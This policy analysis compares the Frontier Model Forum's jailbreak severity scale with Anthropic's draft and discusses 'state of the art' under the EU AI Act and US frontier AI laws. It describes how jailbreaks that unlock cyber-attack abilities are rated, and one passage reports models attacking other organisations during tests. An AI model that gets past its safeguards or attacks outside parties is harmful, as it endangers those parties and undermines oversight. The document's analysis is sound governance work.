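Tom's Hardware found the Forum's scale strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write it. Anthropic very likely did, since it said in the release that it was pleased to support the work. The Forum's announcement does not mention the suspension or that Anthropic, the company at the centre of the dispute, had already proposed much the same scale in its July draft.

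### How the scoring works

Assessors score a jailbreak from 0 to 3 in each of four categories. The table shows both ends of the scale for each category, as Tom's Hardware describes them, and Anthropic's term for the same idea.

| Forum's category | Score of 0 | Score of 3 | Anthropic's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | Attack abilities similar to those of the model without safeguards | Capability gain |
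| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyber attack | Breadth of capability gain |
| Ease of deployment | Needs a highly knowledgeable person to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort to automate an attack task | Ease of weaponization |
| Ease of discovery | Takes a great deal of money, privileged access or special infrastructure to find | Anyone can look it up | Discoverability |

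The first two categories measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. The scores add up to a final rating, which runs from low to critical. Capability gain counts for more than the other categories because it also sets a minimum and maximum for the final rating.

Suppose assessors give a new jailbreak 2 for capability gain, 2 for scope, 1 for ease of deployment and 1 for ease of discovery. Severity is 4 and likelihood is 2, for a total of 6 out of a possible 12. A month later someone publishes the technique, and ease of discovery rises to 3. The total is now

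(2 + 2) + (1 + 3) = 8,

although the model has not changed. Then another company releases a tool that gives attackers the same help without a jailbreak. Capability gain falls to 0. The other three scores still add up to 6, the same as the original total, but the ceiling now applies and the jailbreak no longer has a meaningful rating on this scale. The Forum stresses that a 0 does not make a jailbreak harmless. Developers should still deal with it through their usage policies and ordinary security ratings.

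The ceiling is sensible because without it, a well-known trick that any novice could use for many purposes might get 9 points even if it gave attackers nothing new.

### What changed from Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft keeps the four categories almost intact and mostly changes the scoring. Capability gain now runs from 0 to 4 instead of 0 to 3. The sum of the four scores gives a provisional Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 ("Informational") to CJS-4 ("Critical"). Anthropic meant each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

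Anthropic's draft also lets assessors raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with other known weaknesses. This is a useful safeguard in case the formula misses something important. Tom's Hardware does not mention a similar power in the Forum's version, where capability gain can keep a rating low as well as high.

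The top score for capability gain also means something different. Anthropic reserves it for help that matches or significantly speeds up an expert, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The Forum compares the jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards. If a model is only slightly better than existing tools, a complete jailbreak would deserve a low score for what it adds to those tools, but a 3 because it removes all the safeguards. Careful assessors could therefore reach very different scores unless they know which comparison takes priority.

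The Forum's version of the discovery rating seems better because its 0 depends on how hard the technique is to find, which is closer to what a defender needs to know. Anthropic gives a 0 to a technique that takes months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, but an attacker might independently find the confidential one.

Both scales use a baseline that moves as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw at that time would get a high rating, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would get a 0 today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

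The moving baseline makes sense for a security team deciding what to fix first, but for a regulator it brings back the problem of risk creep, since weak safeguards at a few companies would lower the ratings of everyone else's jailbreaks. Assessors should therefore record the date of each rating and the tools they used for comparison.

### Why the assessors have to agree

The Forum says it will continue to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings and whether the ratings reflect meaningful differences in risk. Ratings that depend too much on the assessor cannot reflect those differences well.

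Small disagreements over scores can add up. If a developer's assessor gives a jailbreak 1 in every category and a government assessor gives it 2, their totals are 4 and 8, which could easily put the jailbreak in different tiers. The developer would then argue that the government had overreacted, much as Anthropic did in June, and the scale would not settle the dispute.

A simple percentage of agreement can also hide the disagreements that matter most. Imagine that two assessors each rate 100 jailbreaks and each call 10 of them critical, but only 3 of these are the same. They agree on those 3 and on the 83 that neither calls critical, so their overall agreement is 86%. This sounds good until one allows for chance. Two people who each picked 10 at random would agree on about 82%. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is then

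(0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22.

The two assessors disagreed on 14 of the 17 jailbreaks that at least one of them called critical. If a regulator suspended every model with a critical jailbreak, its decision in those 14 cases would depend on which assessor it asked. The Forum should therefore publish the agreement for each tier and category as well as an overall figure.

The choice of assessors also matters. Security teams from the member companies may agree because they have similar training and helped to write the rules. The disagreement in June was between a company and a government, so a useful test would include government evaluators and independent researchers, with all assessors scoring the same jailbreaks without seeing each other's answers. The Forum has not said who will take part.

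These outsiders would need good access, because an assessor can hardly tell whether a jailbreak deserves a 3 for capability gain without knowing what the model can do with its safeguards off. Usually only the developer can run that version. Anthropic promised in June to give the government expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, which might be enough for officials but would not help a university researcher.

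There should be many jailbreaks to test. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that research by one of its authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work for many kinds of harmful request, in two of four frontier models. The strongest reason to have a scale is that no company can treat so many findings as emergencies.

### Comments after release

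The Forum invited outside experts to comment until 21 December 2026, about six weeks after the release. This is better than its usual process, which has no public draft. But the member companies had already chosen the categories and the scoring. The Forum says it will review comments "in consultation with our members" and include relevant ones in an updated version. It does not promise to publish the comments or to explain why it rejects any.

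Anthropic asked for feedback on its draft in July, so outsiders had already had four months to criticise similar categories. No published record shows whether that feedback changed anything.

### A useful tool or a convenient one

On a favourable view of this history, the companies supplied something the government needed. Officials had suspended a major product without a public measure of how serious the problem was. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the situation with ordinary software flaws, where the security industry took two decades to learn that it needed a standard way to discuss severity. The best-known result is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The companies had the relevant experts and produced a public scale within five months.

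One criticism of the scale is that companies whose products the government may suspend have written the standard for judging when a suspension is justified. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* made this complaint about Anthropic in July, even though it agreed with the company that the jailbreak was minor. The Fable case gives the complaint some force. If Anthropic's findings are right, the reported jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, so its capability gain would be 0 or close to it. At 0, the jailbreak that led to the suspension would have been rated only informational under Anthropic's own draft.

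That does not mean Anthropic designed the scale to get this answer. Four days before Anthropic announced its four criteria, CNAS, an outside analyst with no model to protect, had proposed four of its own: how many kinds of request a jailbreak works for, whether it works in long tasks as well as single exchanges, how dangerous the unlocked material is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. Three of these overlap heavily with the companies' categories, and CNAS also gives a low rating to capabilities already available. The companies' interests are also not identical, since each would probably like a strict rating for a competitor's jailbreak and a lenient one for its own.

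The categories are therefore probably sound. The conflict of interest matters more in deciding which tools count as the baseline, where one tier ends and the next begins, who does the scoring, and what happens at each tier. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models, rate it, and match the government's response to the rating. This division of labour seems right because the government could use the Forum's categories without letting a developer grade its own product or decide what a critical rating leads to.

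*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal from November, proposes that federal agencies set hazard levels for AI models, rather than for individual jailbreaks, and require safeguards for each level, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels. This would take the most important decisions away from the companies, but the agencies would have the same difficulty getting assessors to agree and would still need the developers' data.

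In its release, the Forum lists policymakers among the people it hopes to support, but it does not report that any government has used or adopted the scale. The Forum advises against relying on Version 1.0 during the comment period, so an agency that used it to justify a suspension before 21 December would be ignoring that advice.

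## "State of the art" in the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

A Forum paper can carry legal weight even if no government adopts it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art, but it does not define that term. A developer accused of weak testing could therefore cite a Forum paper to argue that its methods were good enough. Whether this defense succeeds depends on who must agree that a method is state of the art, which the EU's Code of Practice makes fairly clear.

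### The duty and the ways to show compliance

Article 55 of the Act sets out duties for providers of *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, the Act's name for the most advanced models. According to *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a guide by the law firm Steptoe, providers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyber threats. The obligations began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

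It can be hard for a protocol to be both "standardised" and "state of the art", because a protocol becomes standardised when many people agree to use it, and by then researchers may have found a better one. A company could argue that the Forum's papers are the closest thing this field has to standardised protocols, and a regulator could reply that the methods they describe are out of date.

Most large developers show compliance through the Code of Practice, a voluntary document published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* states that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the Code as adequate for this purpose. Its safety and security chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, sets out what a signatory does:

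1. It writes a framework with its risk tiers and safeguards, and gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
2. Before release, it identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses them (partly through evaluations) and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.
3. It sends the AI Office a report that justifies the decision, normally by the day of release. The report includes all relevant evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.
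4. It updates the report if the justification weakens, and usually every six months for its most capable models.

The Code of Practice states that a signatory's adherence to it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the AI Act.

A harmonised standard would give providers more protection than the Code does. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. As of December 2026, no harmonised standard for general-purpose AI models appears to exist. The Commission's main request under the Act concerned high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. If work on a standard for general-purpose models begins, it will matter more to the Forum than the Code does, because company experts usually help draft technical standards and any Forum practice included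 in the standard would carry the presumption of compliance.

A provider that uses neither the Code nor a standard must convince the Commission that its own approach is adequate. xAI must do this for transparency and copyright because it signed only the Code's safety and security chapter.

### What the two terms mean in the Code

The Code's glossary defines best practice as what is "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risks at a given time. It defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

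So the providers decide what best practice is, and a Forum paper is good but incomplete evidence of what they accept, because the Forum has only six members. The Code's drafters assumed that between 5 and 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. According to Rijo, the research group Epoch AI counted 12 developers with publicly disclosed models above the EU's compute threshold in June 2025. By that count, the Forum would represent at most half of them.

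The Forum's cautious wording also makes its papers weaker evidence that a method is state of the art. A method meets the definition only if providers accept it as the best available, but a paper that lists something developers "may find it valuable to consider" shows only that they know about the method.

The state of the art lies beyond best practice, so developers cannot settle what it is by agreement, even if every provider agrees. A university or government institute can move the forefront of research without any company's consent. The Forum can move it too, but only through the quality of the work. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the Forum's fund paid for, could count as state of the art because it is a good test, regardless of who paid for it.

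Taken literally, the definition means that an excellent method stops being state of the art once every provider adopts it, because it has then become best practice. Providers would have to find something newer even if nothing newer worked. A regulator is unlikely to insist on this. The Code calls for a reading that serves its purpose of managing systemic risk, and under that reading an accepted method should be enough as long as research offers nothing better.

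The Code requires evaluations, risk modelling, risk estimation and elicitation to be "at least state-of-the-art". Risk tiers and safeguards only have to be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The Forum's consensus could therefore help a company more in defending its risk tiers than its evaluations. But Samwald and colleagues add that appropriate measures will often require the state of the art unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk, which limits that help.

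Signatories must also record why they chose a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method, and show the record to the AI Office on request. The Forum's recommendation alone would be a weak justification.

### The Kalkar decision

German lawyers have argued about this choice of words for decades. In 1978 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a licence for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. One question was whether parliament could set the required level of safety with a general formula instead of detailed rules. The court allowed it, and in doing so it compared three formulas that German statutes use:

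| Formula | How an authority or court applies it | What an industry consensus proves |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | It finds out the prevailing view among practitioners | Nearly everything |
| State of the art (*Stand der Technik*) | It looks to the front of technical development and has to enter into the experts' disagreements | Something, but general acceptance is not decisive |
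| State of science and technology | It requires the precautions that the latest science considers necessary, even if they are not yet feasible | Little, if the science points the other way |

According to the court, generally accepted rules are easy to apply because a judge can ask what practitioners do, but they always lag behind technical progress. The stricter formulas keep up with progress but require officials to judge technical disputes themselves.

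EU courts interpret EU law independently, so the German *Kalkar* decision does not bind them. It is still a useful guide, because the Code's "best practice" is close to the German standard of generally accepted rules, and its "state of the art" is close to *Stand der Technik*. If the AI Act had referred to generally accepted practice, an agreement on a method among six large developers would have largely determined what the law required. Because the Act refers to the "state of the art" instead, their agreement is one piece of evidence among others.

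The Code resembles the strictest formula in some respects. Its definition of the state of the art includes research as well as technology, so a method might count before any company has used it. A signatory may also proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. It cannot excuse an unacceptable risk by arguing that nobody has invented a good enough safeguard, just as the operator of a German reactor could not.

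### Who drafted the Code and who signed it

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the three working groups responsible for the safety and security chapter, with six vice-chairs. Their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes nine months of work and several drafts, with feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* refers to hundreds of participants from industry, academia and civil society.

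This process gave outsiders much more influence than the Forum's own procedure does. Developers could comment but did not control the final text, and the people who controlled it were publicly known.

Civil society groups still thought developers had too much access. In spring 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which both monitor lobbying, complained that model providers had their own workshops with the drafters while most other participants had far fewer chances to be heard. Other groups objected that the drafters had made it optional to assess many risks to fundamental rights. The final text partly supports this second complaint. Signatories must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Discrimination and privacy are listed only as examples for signatories to draw on when they look for further risks.

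Five of the Forum's six members signed the Code: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The sixth, Meta, announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act. Meta must therefore show compliance by other means, and Forum papers could matter more to it than to the signatories, since it has no agreed text to rely on. The Code's definitions do not bind Meta, but the AI Office would probably judge Meta against the Code anyway, and it would be hard for Meta to argue that "state of the art" requires less of a company that refused to sign.

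### How much of the Code came from the Forum

Several of the Code's measures resemble advice that the Forum had already published:

| Subject | Earlier Forum paper | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exempting a model by comparing it with an older one | April 2025: run both on the same benchmarks under the same conditions; no error estimate required | Scores no higher than the older model's, within a negligible margin of error, with a wide enough safety margin for uncertainty |
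| Drawing out the model's full ability | April 2025: enough effort to match a realistic attacker | At least match the relevant attackers, with state-of-the-art techniques |
| Time for testing | April 2025: a few days to a couple of weeks for a bottleneck assessment | At least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods |
| Thresholds | February and June 2025: mostly based on capabilities; "significant" left to each company's judgement | Based on capabilities, measurable, applied with a safety margin, and with at least one tier that the model has not reached |

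The closest match, in the first row, is between the Forum's relative assessment and the Code's "similarly safe or safer model". Both let a company skip a full assessment if a new model is no more capable than one already judged safe. But the Code has more conditions. Unless the older model was on the market before the Code came out, it must have been through the full process, and the AI Office must have received the report on it. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. In the earlier example of two models that scored 60% and 62% on 100 biology questions, the result was compatible with an improvement of 15 points, so a company that took the safety margin seriously could not use it to claim the exemption.

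The Code is also firmer about statistics. It requires evaluations to have *internal validity*, meaning that the results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting. The Code lists large enough samples, statistical significance and statistical power among its examples of how to show this. A company could choose other evidence, but one that reported no error estimate would be expected to explain why.

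The biggest difference for thresholds is probably that the Code requires them to be measurable. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the Code, shows what a measurable threshold could look like. A model reaches the draft's cyber tier when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe these tiers and that the draft's descriptions do not always explain how to measure them. Even so, two evaluators could apply the eight-hour test to the same model and expect similar results, which they could not do with a threshold defined by the word "significant".

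The evidence that the Forum influenced any of this is weak. In the third draft, the drafters write that they continue to be informed by "industry best practice" and by the expertise of providers. This shows that developers had some influence, but not that a particular Forum paper did. The final chapter names the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and a report on securing model weights by RAND, an American research organisation, but not the Forum.

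The dates don't help much either. The third draft came out in March 2025, a month before the Forum's main report on evaluation, so ideas could have travelled in either direction or come from a common source. Markus Anderljung, one of the vice-chairs, led the paper that defined frontier AI models for policymakers, according to Rijo. It came out in July 2023, about three weeks before the companies announced the Forum. Developers had already put capability thresholds in their own frameworks, and the drafters could read those directly. The most plausible conclusion is that the companies had real influence on the Code but the Forum's papers added little.

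The Code requires signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model meets the test for "similarly safe or safer" or an early search finds nobody suitable. The evaluators must not depend on the company financially, operationally or through management. The Forum's report on third-party assessment, published a month after the Code, treated outside evaluation as optional, so a signatory that followed only the report would break the Code.

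The Code also calls for independent evaluators to have access to models after release. A company cannot delay or block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days unless there is an exceptional need, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. This is much more generous to evaluators than Anthropic's terms for SecureBio, though the rule covers monitoring of released models and may not apply to SecureBio's review of a risk report.

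### A dispute about a biological test

Suppose a signatory gives its new model 100 practical problems in virology. The model solves 45% of them, while five specialists average 50%. The company concludes that the model is below expert level, finds the risk acceptable and releases the model without having hired an outside evaluator. When the AI Office asks questions, the company cites the Forum's April 2025 report, which allows comparison with experts but sets no minimum number of experts.

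The AI Office can reply in two ways, the first of which is to cite stricter work from elsewhere. In METR's example framework, a developer presumes that a model has reached the biological tier if it does about as well on biology benchmarks as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers had all added safeguards as a precaution. Only better evidence, such as a laboratory study, can overturn the presumption. If the new model matches those models on the benchmarks, the company's conclusion fails this test.

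But METR says the document is an example and does not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework. The company could fairly respond that one institute's draft is no more the state of the art than the Forum's report is. Under the Kalkar approach, the Office would have to show why the stricter method gives a better answer, because the number of institutions on each side would not settle the question.

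The Office's other reply is to examine the test itself, and here it has a much better case. If the five specialists' scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of their average is

15/√5 ≈ 6.7 points.

With so few people, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.8 standard errors in each direction, from roughly 31% to 69%. The model's 45% is well inside that range. The company cannot tell whether its model is better or worse than the experts, and it has treated that uncertainty as a sign of safety. The Office can make this point without new research, because the Code already lists adequate sample sizes.

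A dispute over elicitation would be harder to resolve. Suppose experts working for the Office repeat the test with better tools and some additional training, and the model now solves 63% of the problems. The company objects that no real attacker could do this. The Forum and the Code share the principle that testers should match realistic attackers, so the dispute is purely factual. If most of the improvement came from free tools that anyone can attach to the model, the company did not test hard enough. If it came from retraining that requires the model's weights, and the weights are secure, the company's objection is a good one.

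The Commission would decide first. It would begin by requesting documents, and the AI Office could open a structured dialogue about the company's internal tests. If the documents were insufficient, the Office could run its own evaluation after consulting the AI Board. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission may demand access to the model and its source code, and may appoint experts, including members of the Act's scientific panel. Those experts must be independent of every AI provider, so staff of the Forum's members could not serve.

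According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can ask a provider to take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but that clause does not mention Article 55. The Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so a badly designed test is not enough by itself. It could still fine the provider for breaching Article 55, or restrict or recall the model where necessary. The provider could also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

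Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. The company can challenge a fine in the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. Judges may be reluctant to choose between two scientific methods, and they usually give the Commission some discretion in complex technical assessments. The written record would therefore matter a great deal: the company's reasons for choosing its method, what better methods existed at the time of the test, and whether anyone had managed to use them.

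On these facts the company should lose. The Forum's report would show that comparison with experts is a recognised method, which nobody disputes, but it would not justify using a baseline of five people or the lack of an outside evaluator.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have a transitional period for models released before the obligations took effect in 2025.

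The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mondaq describes one set of requests about safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Other reports give more than 30 as the total for both sets, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer questions about safety.

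cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, and connects the requests to the incidents in which their models attacked other organisations during tests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said there was a clear danger that companies under competitive pressure would release products they had not tested enough. The Office's decision to ask about external evaluations so early is notable because this is where the Code and the Forum differ most.

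A request for information does not allege a breach. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that on 11 October the Commission was still reviewing the replies and had announced no breach. By early December there was still no public sign of a fine, a recall or a compulsory evaluation, so the meaning of "state of the art" has not been tested in a real case.

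Until someone does, how much the Forum's papers count in practice will depend on what the AI Office knows. The Code's chairs warned in July 2025 that nobody at the Office had the job of following developments at the frontier. They wanted a dedicated foresight unit and an AI safety unit of 100 people. An office that cannot keep up with research may treat the developers' account of good practice as the state of the art simply because it is detailed and easy to find.

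The Commission has other sources of advice. Arab 48 reports that it draws on recommendations from a scientific panel of 60 experts, and that Virkkunen spoke of guiding companies on how to evaluate their models and how long to take. Such official guidance would leave far fewer gaps for the Forum's papers to fill. Signatories also have a more direct channel than publishing papers. They have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code consistently. The Office would do well to publish any view of the state of the art that comes out of those meetings, with the supporting evidence, so that researchers outside the companies can challenge it.

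The Code could also affect developers outside Europe. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the Code's safety chapter may indicate which norms will shape expectations worldwide, and the Code's chairs hoped it would be a starting point for global standards. American legislators, however, have made industry agreement more prominent in their wording.

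## "Industry-consensus best practices" in United States law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, was the first American statute on catastrophic risks from frontier models. It requires the largest developers to describe how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into their safety frameworks. Because the clause requires only a description and sets no minimum level of safety, a company can easily satisfy it by following the Forum's papers or by doing much less.

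### What California's clause requires

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires some AI companies to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers ten subjects. The first is standards and best practices, and the others include thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased models. The requirement applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

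The framework has to describe how the company "approaches" each subject. A company could write that it reviews the Forum's papers every year and adopts the advice that suits its models. A company that said it had found no consensus worth adopting might also comply, though publishing that statement would be embarrassing. The Act does not define industry consensus or say how many companies have to agree. It encourages, but does not require, disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice.

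The Act has more force once a company has made a specific promise. If a company promises in its framework to use at least 300 participants in every uplift study and then uses 30, California's Attorney General can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the company had promised only "an appropriate number", the Attorney General would have a much weaker case. The law therefore gives companies a reason to write vaguely, and the Forum's papers give them a reputable source of vague wording, since they list many things that developers "may" consider.

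A company can also change its promises without anyone's approval, though if the change is material, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The penalty is also small, since a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the duty covers, though several violations would cost more.

It also matters which document counts as the framework, because a company can use separate documents to keep its more ambitious promises out of the one that the state can enforce. OpenAI already had its Preparedness Framework when it released a separate Frontier Governance Framework in 2026. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* describes the newer framework as expressly designed to match the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic had published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, alongside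 its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk still applies to both kinds of document, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

The Act sets a stricter baseline than the Forum proposed. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already publicly available in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". The baseline therefore includes textbooks but not competitors' chatbots, whereas the Forum's 2025 comment to NIST proposed one that could include competitors' models. A developer in California cannot use this exclusion to dismiss a danger on the grounds that another company's model already creates it, but it could still argue that its own model would not "materially contribute" to the harm.

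### The case for leaving the content open

The Legislature stated in its findings that the major developers had voluntarily made the publication of frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough. It then made publication mandatory, which required little change from the Forum's members because they already had frameworks.

*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes the Act as a lighter approach than SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Companies can fill in the Act's requirements "as they establish best practices". Benchmarks go out of date quickly, which was a good reason not to write test methods into a statute.

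A statute can leave details for a public agency to fill in, but California's SB 53 gives no agency the power to decide what counts as a good evaluation. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General make rules about definitions such as "frontier model". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the final version removed this power and left the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the Legislature.

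Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that federal agencies should be able to start a formal standard-setting process and hold companies to the resulting standards. The group accepts that these standards could draw on best practices that emerge from the industry's own commitments. It disagrees with California's approach mainly about who should have the final say, and it seems right on this point. An agency could, for instance, start with the Forum's advice on elicitation and add the sample sizes and error estimates that the Forum left out.

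### Whose consensus counts

The six companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 could, like the Forum, claim to speak for the industry. According to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, the signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Only four of them belong to the Forum, and Forum members Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. If the two groups recommended different methods, a developer could choose the easier one and truthfully describe it as the practice of several leading companies.

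The Forum's advice could also enter a framework as a national standard if a federal body adopted it first. In February 2024 the Forum became a founding member of the consortium that supported the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST that later became CAISI. Membership was not a privileged position, since the consortium began with more than 200 members, including all six companies that now belong to the Forum.

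The Frontier Model Forum has since sent comments to federal bodies on five subjects:

- NIST's draft guidelines on the misuse of powerful models, known as AI 800-1 (September 2024)
- the safety of chemical and biological AI models (December 2024)
- the White House's AI Action Plan (March 2025)
- the outline of a NIST standard for testing AI (September 2025)
- the security of AI agents (March 2026)

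Meserole's testimony in June 2026 took the Forum's views directly to the House subcommittee responsible for cyber security.

It is hard to tell how much any of this changed. The Forum recommended measuring marginal risk in July 2024, about six weeks before it commented on AI 800-1. NIST's second draft, published in January 2025, put more emphasis on marginal risk. The timing is consistent with the Forum having influenced the draft, but supporters of open-weight models had pressed for the same change, because their models look less dangerous when the baseline includes everything already available. NIST could easily have made the change without hearing from the Forum. It does not appear to have published a final version of AI 800-1.

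This route is still better for the public than direct reliance on the Forum's papers. NIST invites comments from everyone, publishes its drafts, and can reject what the companies propose. But a developer could later cite an adopted suggestion as official guidance, and few readers would know that the developer's own association had proposed it.

### What an auditor would check

A vague framework does less harm if a qualified outsider can say that the company's methods are not good enough. American laws and proposals differ widely on this kind of outside review.

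New York nearly adopted a standard independent of companies' own frameworks. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the version of the RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in 2025 required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. The state could have enforced that rule even against a company that had faithfully followed a weak framework. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's. The final Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies mainly on published frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections, and does not require an independent audit.

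Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law requires large frontier developers to undergo annual third-party audits, a requirement Mondaq calls the first of its kind. The audits begin in 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a summary of a law firm's post. However, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that the auditors check only whether a company has followed its own framework.

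In the imagined virus trial, for example, the success rate rose from 20% to 40%. Suppose the company's framework classifies a model as dangerous once it raises the success rate by 30 percentage points. The measured rise is 20 points, so the company releases the model without further safeguards.

An auditor in Illinois would confirm that the company ran the trial, calculated the difference and applied its own rule, and the company would pass. An auditor with the power to judge adequacy could point out that the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 43 points, so the true rise could be well above 30. They could also ask why the company chose 30.

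In September 2026 California passed two laws about the people who do such checks. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes a system, created by one of them, SB 813, for certifying *independent verification organisations*. These organisations will review models for safety risks and recommend ways to address them, rather than order changes. Their reviews are closer to an adequacy review, because a verifier can look at the danger itself as well as the company's paperwork.

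AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. These auditors assess compliance with state law. For a frontier developer, much of that assessment would concern SB 53, which requires the company to follow its own framework.

The most ambitious federal proposal is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft in June 2026. Under the draft, CAISI would license verification organisations, and every frontier developer would have to hire one for regular audits. The auditors would judge whether the developer's measures were adequate for catastrophic risks and, if not, recommend changes. Transformer notes that the draft did not require developers to make them, though an aide to Trahan said the introduced bill would.

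In exchange, the draft would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. States could not strengthen their frontier safety rules in that time, even if the federal audits proved weak. Supporters think this is a fair trade for starting to build federal capacity now. Their argument has some force, since only the federal government can license auditors nationwide, but states would give up powers they already have for a system that does not yet exist.

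House Democrats signalled strong opposition before the midterm elections, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical. According to Tam, the congressional proposals for mandatory audits had not become law as of late November. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Who checks | What they compare the company with |
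|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Attorney General, by suing | Mainly its own framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | The state | Mainly its own framework |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; audits from 2028 | Independent auditor, every year | Its own framework |
| California SB 813 | Signed in September 2026 | Certified verification organisation | The safety risks it finds |
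| California AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | Registered auditor | State law |
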